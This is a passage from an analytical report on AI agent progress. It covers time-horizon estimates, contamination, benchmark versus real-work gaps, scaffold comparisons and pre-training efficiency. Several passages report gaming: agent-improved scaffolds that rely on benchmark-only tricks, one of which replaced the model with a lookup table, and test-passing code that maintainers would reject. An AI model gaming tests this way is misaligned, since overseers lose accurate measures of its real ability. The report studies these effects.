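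Test questions may also have entered the training data directly. Witkin matched 35 of the task families in METR's original set to records of how much had become public. Solutions were available online for 11 of them, and the tasks themselves were online for another 10. However, METR later found that leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons very little. Practice on similar work could still have lengthened the horizons, even if the models had not memorised any answers.

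Data can't be the whole explanation, because an existing model often succeeds at longer tasks when given a larger token budget. Agents can also notice a failed step and try again, which the formula doesn't account for. And over the past few years developers have increased data, computation and model size together. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to train the same model on different amounts of relevant data and measure the horizon each time.

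### Does each new field need its own data?

If the gain comes from practice on relevant steps, developers have to pay for new training data in every field. Hospital work and legal work, for example, would each need their own experts, records of work for the model to imitate, and scoring rules. Progress could continue this way for a long time, but only in fields valuable enough to justify the cost of the data. Developers would start with the fields where data is cheapest, so later gains would cost more.

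Long tasks in different fields also require many of the same skills. A programmer and an accountant both divide the work into parts, keep track of what remains, check results and look for the cause of errors. A model that learned these skills from code might need only a little more training to apply them to accounting.

AI could also reduce the cost of making tasks. A model can remove a working feature from a software project and then ask another model to restore it. The project's tests check the result, and the original code shows that a solution exists. If models could also create tasks this way for less structured work, developers would depend much less on paid experts.

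METR's comparison of fields gives mixed evidence on whether coding gains carry over. Time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were much shorter, partly because of poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. Horizons in the other fields also grew fairly regularly, but not all at the same rate.

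The gap of 40 to 100 times for computer use equals five to seven doublings. At one doubling every seven months, computer use would take three to four years to reach the level software had when the gap was measured. This delay would be consistent with either general progress from a lower starting point or separate training that began later.

The similar result for mathematics is weak evidence of transfer, because developers train models directly on mathematics. Marcus argues that the techniques behind Claude Mythos Preview probably work best in coding and mathematics, where answers can be formally checked. The slower progress on WeirdML V2 suggests limits even within programming.

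Epoch AI's indexes show that different models lead in different fields. In September 2026 it reported these scores:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, probably because the companies chose different training tasks. If all skill came from one general ability, the same model should have led in both fields. Both models were still near the top overall, so the differences between fields were in addition to a large shared improvement.

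Figures from OpenAI's own research work complicate the idea that coding agents are good only at code. The table combines its November report with further figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Some rows are broad categories and others are particular kinds of task, so they may overlap:

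| Work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents did better at communication and analysis than at several kinds of programming, the opposite of what we would expect if their skill were limited to coding. But the tasks differ in length and difficulty, and a failed program is easier to spot than a summary that misses the point. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved.

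AI agents already help make training tasks for AI, but they succeed at building environments 29% of the time, so people have to check or finish most of the work. Models have also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models may be better at producing many variations of a working task than at designing a new kind of task.

At OpenAI, use of Codex outside engineering has grown quickly. The average lawyer or recruiter there now produces more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex instead of ChatGPT. Lawyers, finance staff and recruiters began using Codex for most of this work around April 2026, later than engineers did, but they switched much faster. They evidently find a coding agent useful, perhaps because it can handle files and run tools, but these figures don't measure how often it does legal or recruiting work correctly.

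Open-ended research is a harder test of planning and error correction. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents tried to answer the main questions of two AI papers that human researchers had written but not yet published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computation. Those researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

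The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own AI reviews identified many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

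Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. But the agents' records are direct evidence that the agents failed to use time, feedback and money well. If training on code had given them a general ability to manage long projects, it should have helped here, because the subject was AI research and much of the work was programming.

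### Passing tests is easier than doing the job

Even within software, agents' scores depend on what the tests check. In March 2026 METR examined code changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*. At that rate, a model that passes the tests on 74% of tasks would produce acceptable work on about 37%.

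A change can pass every test and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code or break something the tests don't cover. Reinforcement learning on tests doesn't penalise these faults. But METR points out that agents might do better with human feedback or better instructions. A human programmer can usually revise a rejected change, so the finding does not mean half of the work is worthless.

METR saw a similar gap when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made disastrous mistakes when they tried to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. In a study from early 2025, experienced open-source developers gained little or no productivity from AI tools, even though models at the time had time horizons of about an hour.

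Witkin also points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks. Messier tasks have more features of real work, such as changing surroundings or mistakes that can't be undone. Although models did worse on these tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that they were improving at similar rates on the messier and tidier ones.

Some Google employees have raised similar doubts about their company's own model, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by iDNES.cz. They questioned whether Gemini 4 Argon's test scores matched its uneven performance at programming, including on websites and apps. Others at the company believed it had caught up with its rivals.

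### The dispute over real work

In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark trends greatly overstate both what agents can do at work and how fast they are improving. He cited an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, 33 times shorter than a benchmark-based estimate, and one of nine minutes at Google, 41 times shorter. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

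OpenAI published enough figures for a rough check. In March its agents completed 23% of tasks that take people two to four hours, and 13% of those that take four to eight. By October the rates were 46% and 35%. If each group stands at the geometric middle of its range, the tasks are 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes long. METR's logistic curve can then pass through the two points. In a form that is easier to calculate with, the curve is

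ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

For October, the left side is −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones. The longer tasks take twice as long, so β is the difference, 0.46, and h comes to 2 hours 13 minutes. The same steps give these results for both months:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
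| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% horizon for October agrees with Naam's, although he adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. That horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, which supports his claim of slow growth. The 50% horizon, however, grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend but slower than its recent one. How fast progress on real work appears therefore depends heavily on the success rate one chooses.

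The 80% figures are also less certain, because they come from extending the curve down to tasks a tenth as long as those used in the calculation, and a small change in the steepness β changes them a lot. METR's benchmark has the same weakness.

Failures unrelated to the model can keep the 80% horizon short. If one task in ten is impossible because of a broken tool or missing information, an agent has to complete 89% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. Better models would then improve faster on long tasks than on short ones. Naam tried to correct for such failures, but nobody can tell exactly how many there were.

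The size of Naam's gap also depends on the benchmark figure. He estimated an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI by extrapolating from a rule of thumb that five points on the capabilities index correspond to one doubling of that horizon. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The true gap is probably larger than that, since OpenAI's October models were newer.

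Differences between the kinds of worker being compared could explain much of the gap. METR found a 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know the code well, adjusting for that difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2- and 7-fold.

Changes in what people delegate could bias the growth rate in either direction. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some improvement. They may also learn which requests work and stop making those that fail, which would exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI would need to run old and new models on a fixed sample of its tasks to remove this bias.

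In the months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar reports that work that appears finished can also contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon may still save a researcher hours, even though it can't do the work alone.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) supports the cautious part of Naam's argument. The company found no significant acceleration of its AI research from start to finish, although it was automating some parts of that work with people still involved. The nine-minute figure covers only one period, so it doesn't show how fast Google's agents were improving.

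Before Naam's post, Mowshowitz had used METR's investigation of Anthropic to reach the opposite conclusion. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This makes it harder to argue that progress in general had slowed, though it is compatible with a short horizon on real tasks, because a fast rate of improvement can start from a low level. Naam accepts that Anthropic sped up, but attributes much of this to the company catching up with its rivals.

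Code that people have accepted also provides evidence of growth. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes that about 500 accounts contributed to OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change without AI. The share of contributors' working days that produced more than 24 hours of work, by these estimates, rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later.

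These changes had to be good enough for the project to accept, unlike many of the test-passing changes that METR examined. But the time estimates came from AI, and large changes are not always valuable. The agents may also have had help from an engineer who divided up the job, ran several agents at once and corrected their work.

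## Scaffolds: what they add, and whether better models make them unnecessary

Every agent needs a scaffold, but in 2026 tests on software work, strong models did about as well with simple scaffolds as with elaborate ones. Elaborate scaffolds helped more when the model was weaker or the work was unfamiliar. Any particular scaffold tends to help less as models improve, though stronger models can also use scaffolds that older ones couldn't, and sometimes write their own.

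### One task in three scaffolds

Take METR's eight-hour task of speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies.

ReAct is a single loop that runs each command the model writes, returns the result, and keeps a record of both. An agent might read a tool's code, time it, rewrite the slowest function, and then find that the tool's results have changed. The model has to do all the planning and checking itself, and a bad command runs as soon as the model writes it.

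Triframe adds several steps before each action. One copy of the model suggests a strategy. Several others each propose an action, such as measuring which function is slowest or rewriting the main loop in a faster language. Further copies rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. This allows alternatives to be compared and checked before each action, but it requires many more calls to the model.

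Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has a simple main loop, but the main agent can start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps. In this example, a helper could find every place that uses the slow function and return a short summary, so the main agent has less to read. Claude Code's instructions also tell the agent to keep a to-do list on long tasks, which here might start with measuring the speed and end with confirming that the results still match. OpenAI's Codex scaffold is closer to ReAct, with a better tool for editing files and much longer instructions.

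Coding scaffolds also differ in how much they leave to the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares their source code and reports that one gives the model no tools and another gives it 35. The model decides what happens next in some scaffolds, while the user or a fixed program decides in others.

### The 2023 estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses published results to estimate the compute-equivalent gains of methods that improve a finished model. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most gains were more than fivefold and some more than twentyfold, although adapting the model typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

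Their main scaffold estimate was for LATS, an agent that explores several approaches as branches of a tree and tests its code to decide which branch to pursue. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS also used about 80 times as much inference compute. On a question-answering test, the estimated gain was about 400-fold, though this came from a line through only two data points.

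Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for several scaffolds, because there was too little data or because a model without the scaffold couldn't attempt the task. One was Parsel, which splits a programming problem into small functions and searches for a combination that passes the tests. It solved 25.5% of the problems in one benchmark, while two earlier coding systems had each solved at most 14.5%.

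Developers have since trained some of these methods into their models. In 2023, prompting a model to think step by step brought a gain of more than ninefold on many tests. Reasoning models now think step by step without special prompting.

Scaffolds still mattered a great deal for the models of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a basic scaffold and 62% with a stronger one, according to a study by Pimpale and colleagues cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026).

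### METR's comparison

Claude Code and Codex have had a lot of engineering work, so some people suspected that METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, were making its time-horizon estimates too short. In February 2026 METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its existing ones for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Preliminary measurements suggested that each model did better in that METR scaffold than in the other one.

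The researcher who ran the test made small changes to Claude Code and Codex, such as telling the agents how many tokens they had left. When either one did much worse than METR's scaffold on a task, the researcher read the records to look for technical faults. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so these runs were rescored. The researcher also checked all the runs for cheating.

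To see whether any difference could be due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier trials of Claude Code and Codex with other models hadn't shown major improvements either.

The companies' scaffolds might have needed more tokens than METR's. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, and Claude Code's results hadn't clearly levelled off by the end of its budget. METR therefore raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens and measured it again, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

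METR's versions of the two products were also somewhat rough, and extra instructions not to give up early might have helped moderately. The coding-specialised GPT-5-Codex might benefit more from the Codex scaffold than GPT-5 did, though the researcher doubted that its horizon would be more than twice as long. Even a doubling would equal only three or four months of progress at the recent pace. The test makes a very large advantage unlikely but can't rule out a modest one, because horizon estimates have wide margins of error.

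Many programmers, by contrast, noticed a step change in late 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 alongside a major update to Claude Code, and some gave most of the credit to the scaffold. METR responds that people mostly use these products interactively and often check the agent's work, whereas its tests leave the agent to work alone. In those tests, GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs with a short report offering more help, although there was no user to read it. Real work probably also involves a different mix of tasks than the tests do.

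This answer explains the result, but it also means that time horizons don't measure whatever a scaffold adds to cooperation between a person and an agent. The programmers' experience doesn't settle the question either, because the model and the scaffold changed at about the same time.

The comparison weakens the explanation that better-engineered scaffolds caused much of the recent growth in time horizons. If they had, Opus 4.5 should have done clearly worse in ReAct. The comparison doesn't weaken Marcus's broader claim, which also credits code interpreters and automatic checking, because all four scaffolds let the model run code.

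### Separating the scaffold from the model

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 real software tasks. The simplest scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The agents solved these shares of the tasks:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
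| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Only the results of Inkling, the weakest model, varied much between scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in results, differences between models 2.7% and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was variation from run to run.

These shares depend heavily on what the researchers compared. The three models were fairly close in strength, so the choice of model couldn't explain much, and scores near 100% leave little room for a scaffold to help. However, results were similar on the 51 hardest tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every scaffold and Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45, while Inkling solved 21 to 32.

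The pattern also holds when scores are well below the maximum. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, and the agents solved between 38% and 50%. Changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by at most 8 points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task varied about 40-fold across scaffolds. A better scaffold can therefore save a lot of money without helping the model solve more tasks.

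Scaffolds made more difference on GAIA, a test of general assistance that includes browsing the web and reading files. Starace ran five models in ReAct and in two scaffolds that separate planning from action. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 4 to 6 points.

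Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. But among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from the planning scaffolds on the harder tasks. This is evidence against the idea that scaffolds matter less with every new model. It is limited evidence, though, because ReAct had different web tools from the other scaffolds, and all the models ran with their reasoning mode off. The planning scaffolds may have provided the kind of reasoning that these models can do themselves when that mode is on.

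On τ-bench, a customer-service test, GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% with ReAct to 67% with a scaffold based on tool calls, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). ReAct was also the worst scaffold for the two Claude models in the comparison. Each combination of model and scaffold covered only 15 tasks, so GPT-4o's gap is four tasks.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest analysis. Its main data set covers 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. Across all nine, the researchers couldn't tell whether models or scaffolds accounted for more of the lasting differences in performance. They estimated an 84% probability that results on individual tasks depended more on the scaffold than on the model. Changing the scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without raising its average score.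 The comparison of scaffolds is fairly weak, though, because no benchmark had more than three.

A scaffold's effect on safety test results also depends on the task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the scaffold alone explained about 0.5% of the variation in results, while the particular combination of scaffold and benchmark explained 1.5%.

Together, the studies suggest that scaffolds now matter least when strong models are coding. One likely reason is that developers train these models heavily on command-line work, so they have already learned to plan, run tests and correct mistakes in that setting.

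### Scaffolds that AI improves

AI agents can also improve scaffolds. An agent reads the records of failed attempts, edits the scaffold's instructions, tools or memory, and tests the new version, often many times. If this worked reliably, gains from scaffolds would be much easier to repeat.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), ten rounds of this process raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9%. The finished scaffold also raised the scores of three other model families by 5 to 10 points.

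Those gains were on the benchmark that had guided the improvements, so they don't show that the scaffold would help with new tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on a corrected version of the benchmark. They used 45 tasks to improve the scaffold, 10 to choose the best version and 34 to test it. Across three models, the original and improved scaffolds both averaged 63.2% on the test tasks. They had switched off a part of the method that looks for scaffolds elsewhere, which may partly explain why their result differed from the earlier one. The earlier scaffold also did well on SWE-bench Verified without further changes, so some of its improvements were probably useful more generally.

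Wang and colleagues also compared improving the scaffold with trying each task several times. Without test results to guide them, agents averaged 68.2% on a single attempt with the original scaffold and 72.3% when they made five attempts and chose the best themselves. When a similar budget was spent on improving the scaffold, they averaged 67.4%.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate the causes of such gains. The researchers measured the effect of extra computation by giving the original scaffold as much inference compute as the improved one used. They also removed tricks that worked only on the benchmark being tested. Across 21 cases with a clear gain, these tricks accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%, leaving at most 32% for improvements that might work elsewhere.

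The most extreme tricks replaced the language model altogether. In a simulated household, one improved scaffold never called the model, yet it succeeded on every task used to develop it. It had grown into a 503-line program with a table of likely places for 47 kinds of object.

More of the gain on SWE-bench Verified could have been real. Four Qwen models improved by 8 to 33 points there with one method, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing. Two of the Qwen models then did worse than before on new tasks. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) also found that a weaker model benefited much more from scaffolds written by other models, and that a scaffold could make a strong model worse. The paper suggests that scaffolds mainly help a model use abilities it already has but applies unreliably.

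The result was very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Wang and colleagues let agents write their own memory notes, instructions and tools during play, and compared them with agents in a fixed scaffold. Scores measure how efficiently the agent plays relative to humans. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43 in the fixed scaffold and 78 when it wrote its own, while GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21 to 38. The agents wrote tools that compared one screen with the next or marked routes, and some of these tools let them solve games that no other set-up had solved.

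On longer simulation games, the gains over Claude Code and Codex were 13% for Opus 4.8 and 9% for GPT-5.4. In both experiments, the agent adapted its scaffold to one game. This kind of gain is repeatable in that an agent can write a new scaffold for each job, but the user pays for it each time.

When AI writes the scaffold, progress also depends more on the model. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) compared how well different models improve scaffolds and found that the choice of model mattered more than the coding software the model worked in.

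### Teams of agents

A scaffold can also divide a job among several agents, for example by putting one in charge or having them debate an answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, designs and tasks. Compared with a single agent, groups of agents scored up to 81% higher on financial analysis that divides easily into parts, but up to 70% lower on planning in which each step depends on the one before.

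Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. *PACE* (2026) summarises a later version of this work, in which teams did worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded at about 45% of tasks.

A simple calculation shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a single agent succeeds with probability p. A team rescues a share r of the jobs that the single agent would have failed, but coordination errors spoil a share s of those it would have completed. The change in the success rate is

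(1 − p)r − ps

which is zero when p = r / (r + s). If r is 9% and s is 11%, the threshold is 45%. The team gains 5 points when the single agent succeeds at 20% of jobs and loses 5 points when it succeeds at 70%. A stronger model leaves fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil. The threshold isn't fixed, however, because better models may also make fewer coordination errors.

Some of the apparent benefit of teams comes from using more tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents matched or beat five team designs when both had the same number of reasoning tokens, except when the single agent could no longer make good use of all the text it was given. *PACE* cites a study in which agents that had to reach a consensus used two to three times as many tokens as one agent correcting itself, but were no more accurate.

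Teams of agents have done better where a computer can check each part of the work. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs and prove them correct. One team design splits each proof into smaller goals and shares information between them. For this team, extending a single run was the best use of extra computation up to about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked in sequence, starting a fresh attempt was better after about 22 calls. The proof checker probably helps by stopping one agent's mistake from spreading to the others. Few jobs have such a strict check, so this result may not carry over to ordinary office work.

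### Do later models absorb the gain?

One view is that a scaffold brings a one-time gain, because developers train later models to do the same thing without it. Another is that every stronger model makes new scaffolds worthwhile. Both can be true if people give stronger models harder tasks.

Suppose one bad action ruins a job, and Triframe asks for three proposals before each step. If the proposals fail independently and the raters always recognise a good one, a step goes wrong only when all three proposals are bad. A 10% failure rate per step then falls to 0.1%, and a 1% rate to one in a million. The chances of finishing the job are:

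| Failure rate per step | Steps in the job | One proposal per step | Three proposals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 12% | 98% |
| 1% | 20 | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 200 | 13% | over 99.9% |

The better model hardly needs the scaffold for the old job, but it benefits as much as ever on a job ten times longer.

Real scaffolds don't work nearly this well. By this calculation, GPT-5 should have had a far longer horizon in Triframe than in Codex's single loop, but METR found no clear difference. The model probably makes the same mistake in all three proposals, or the raters miss it. Extra copies of a model can correct its careless slips but can't supply knowledge it lacks.

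The coding results suggest that better models absorb what scaffolds add. A stronger set-up nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, while two years later a bare command line was enough for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on similar work. The tests differ, and the earlier gain may not have come from the scaffold alone, so this comparison shows only the direction of change. Absorption doesn't undo a gain, because the ability remains without the scaffold.

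Other evidence supports the second account. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that many methods start to work only once models are large enough. On ARC-AGI-3, the stronger model gained twice as many points from writing its own tools as the weaker one, though both improved their scores by about 80%. The games were new to the models, while the coding tasks were familiar, so scaffolds may continue to help most on tasks that developers have done little to train models for.

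In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested whether a model could learn to match its scaffolded performance without the scaffold. They ran a model with 1.7 billion parameters in a scaffold that generates many solutions to a competition mathematics problem and combines them in stages. Then they trained the same model to imitate those runs in a single answer. With the scaffold, the model solved 43.6% of the problems, using 85 model calls per problem. Without it, the trained model levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. In smaller experiments on other tasks, a model of the same size could match a simpler scaffold on familiar problems, and longer written reasoning could also make up the difference.

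The gap has a theoretical explanation, which a maze of rooms joined by one-way doors can illustrate. With a scaffold, the model only has to say whether a door leads from one room to another, which is easy. The scaffold keeps a list of the rooms reached so far and queries the model about each one's exits until it finds the way out or has no rooms left to try. Without a scaffold, a model that has a fixed number of layers and writes out only a little working can do very few calculations in sequence. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no amount of training will let such a model solve every maze of this kind.

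Developers can therefore train a model to do alone what it did with a scaffold, but they may need a larger model or longer reasoning. They could try to repeat the gain by using a scaffold to produce solutions that the model can't reach alone, training the next model on them, and then putting that model in a new scaffold. The experiments by Gai and colleagues used small models and trained them only by imitation, so reinforcement learning might teach a model more of what the scaffold adds. If the same limit applies to the largest models, though, each round will need extra computation, either in training or every time someone uses the model.

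## Pre-training efficiency: what the longest record of algorithmic progress shows

Agent scaffolds and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks have only a few years of results, but the record for pre-training goes back to 2012, which is long enough to show what repeated progress looks like. Over that time, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell two- to threefold a year. Later experiments suggest that most of this fall came from two changes made five years apart, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas, and that both changes became more valuable as developers used more computation.

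### The standard estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compiles results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Each result is a model's loss on a standard collection of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

They started from a known rule that relates loss to a model's size and its training data:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

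L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, and A, B, α and β are constants. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of text worth more every year, so that N and D act as if they were larger:

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the yearly rates of progress. Fitting the formula to the 231 models gives both rates. Because training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, the two rates can be added together. If effective size doubles every 24 months and effective data every 12, the computation needed for a given loss halves every 1 / (1/24 + 1/12) = 8 months.

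The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. At that rate, a developer can match last year's model with about 2.7 times less computation. Ho and colleagues extrapolated that better methods produced a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the computation used grew about a millionfold. They warned that no comparison within their data showed a saving close to 22,000-fold.

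The estimate also can't separate better algorithms from better data, and it assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. If the developers with the most computation also have the best methods, the effect of one can be counted as the effect of the other. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, acknowledged that because of this problem, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

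Ho and colleagues also checked whether the pace of progress had changed by comparing the periods before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017 showed a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards. Researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, that year. Earlier models mostly used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer can relate each piece directly to the ones before it.

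### Removing innovations one at a time

If dozens of small inventions produced the gain, removing them from a modern model should make it thousands of times less efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

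Each part tested gave less than a twofold gain in efficiency. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range gave a 1.87-fold gain. A better rule for correcting the network after each error gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of marking each word's position gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changing the schedule for shrinking the corrections during training made less than a 5% difference.

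The gains didn't multiply either. The individual results implied that undoing four of the changes together would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. An old part can perform badly when it is swapped in alone because it doesn't suit the newer parts around it.

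At this small scale, moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer increased training efficiency 7.9-fold. Adding other studies' estimates for changes the experiments didn't cover, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is almost 300 times larger.

Scale explained most of the gap. The team trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared the computation each design needed. To match a Transformer at a poor level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much. At a better level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's training in 2023, gave these gains over an LSTM:

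| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The better balance between model size and training text came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending extra computation mostly on larger models. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, a DeepMind study of a model named Chinchilla showed that the two should grow about equally, each by about 3.2 times for the same tenfold increase. The mistake wasted little computation at small budgets but more as budgets grew.

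The total of 3,360 works out at about 2.1-fold a year, somewhat slower than the standard estimate. It is also very sensitive to the measured difference between the two trends. Changing that difference by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper had a total of 6,930. Ho points out in his review that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of computation. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better at large scale than the extrapolation implies. But the Transformer and the better balance still accounted for most of the gain throughout the range the team tested.

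### A fixed multiplier and a better exponent

In these experiments, loss followed a simple rule:

ℓ = A × C^(−α)

Here ℓ is the part of the loss that training can remove, C is the computation, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as computation grows.

Some improvements cut the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. A method that halves it lets a developer reach the same loss with 5 × 10¹⁵ operations instead of 10¹⁶, or with 5 × 10²¹ instead of 10²². On a logarithmic compute axis, the whole loss curve shifts sideways by the same distance, and α stays the same.

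A better exponent makes the curve steeper, so the saving grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for an early type of Transformer, with values of 39.7 and 74.9 for A. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more computation an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with computation C:

gain = (39.7 / 74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.328

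The table compares this with a fixed twofold gain:

| Computation used by the newer method | Fixed multiplier | Early Transformer compared with LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ operations | 2 | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 280 |
| 10²² | 2 | 1,300 |

Only the top row is close to the range of the experiments. The last figure combines the effects of the Transformer and the better balance, because both designs in this comparison use a good balance.

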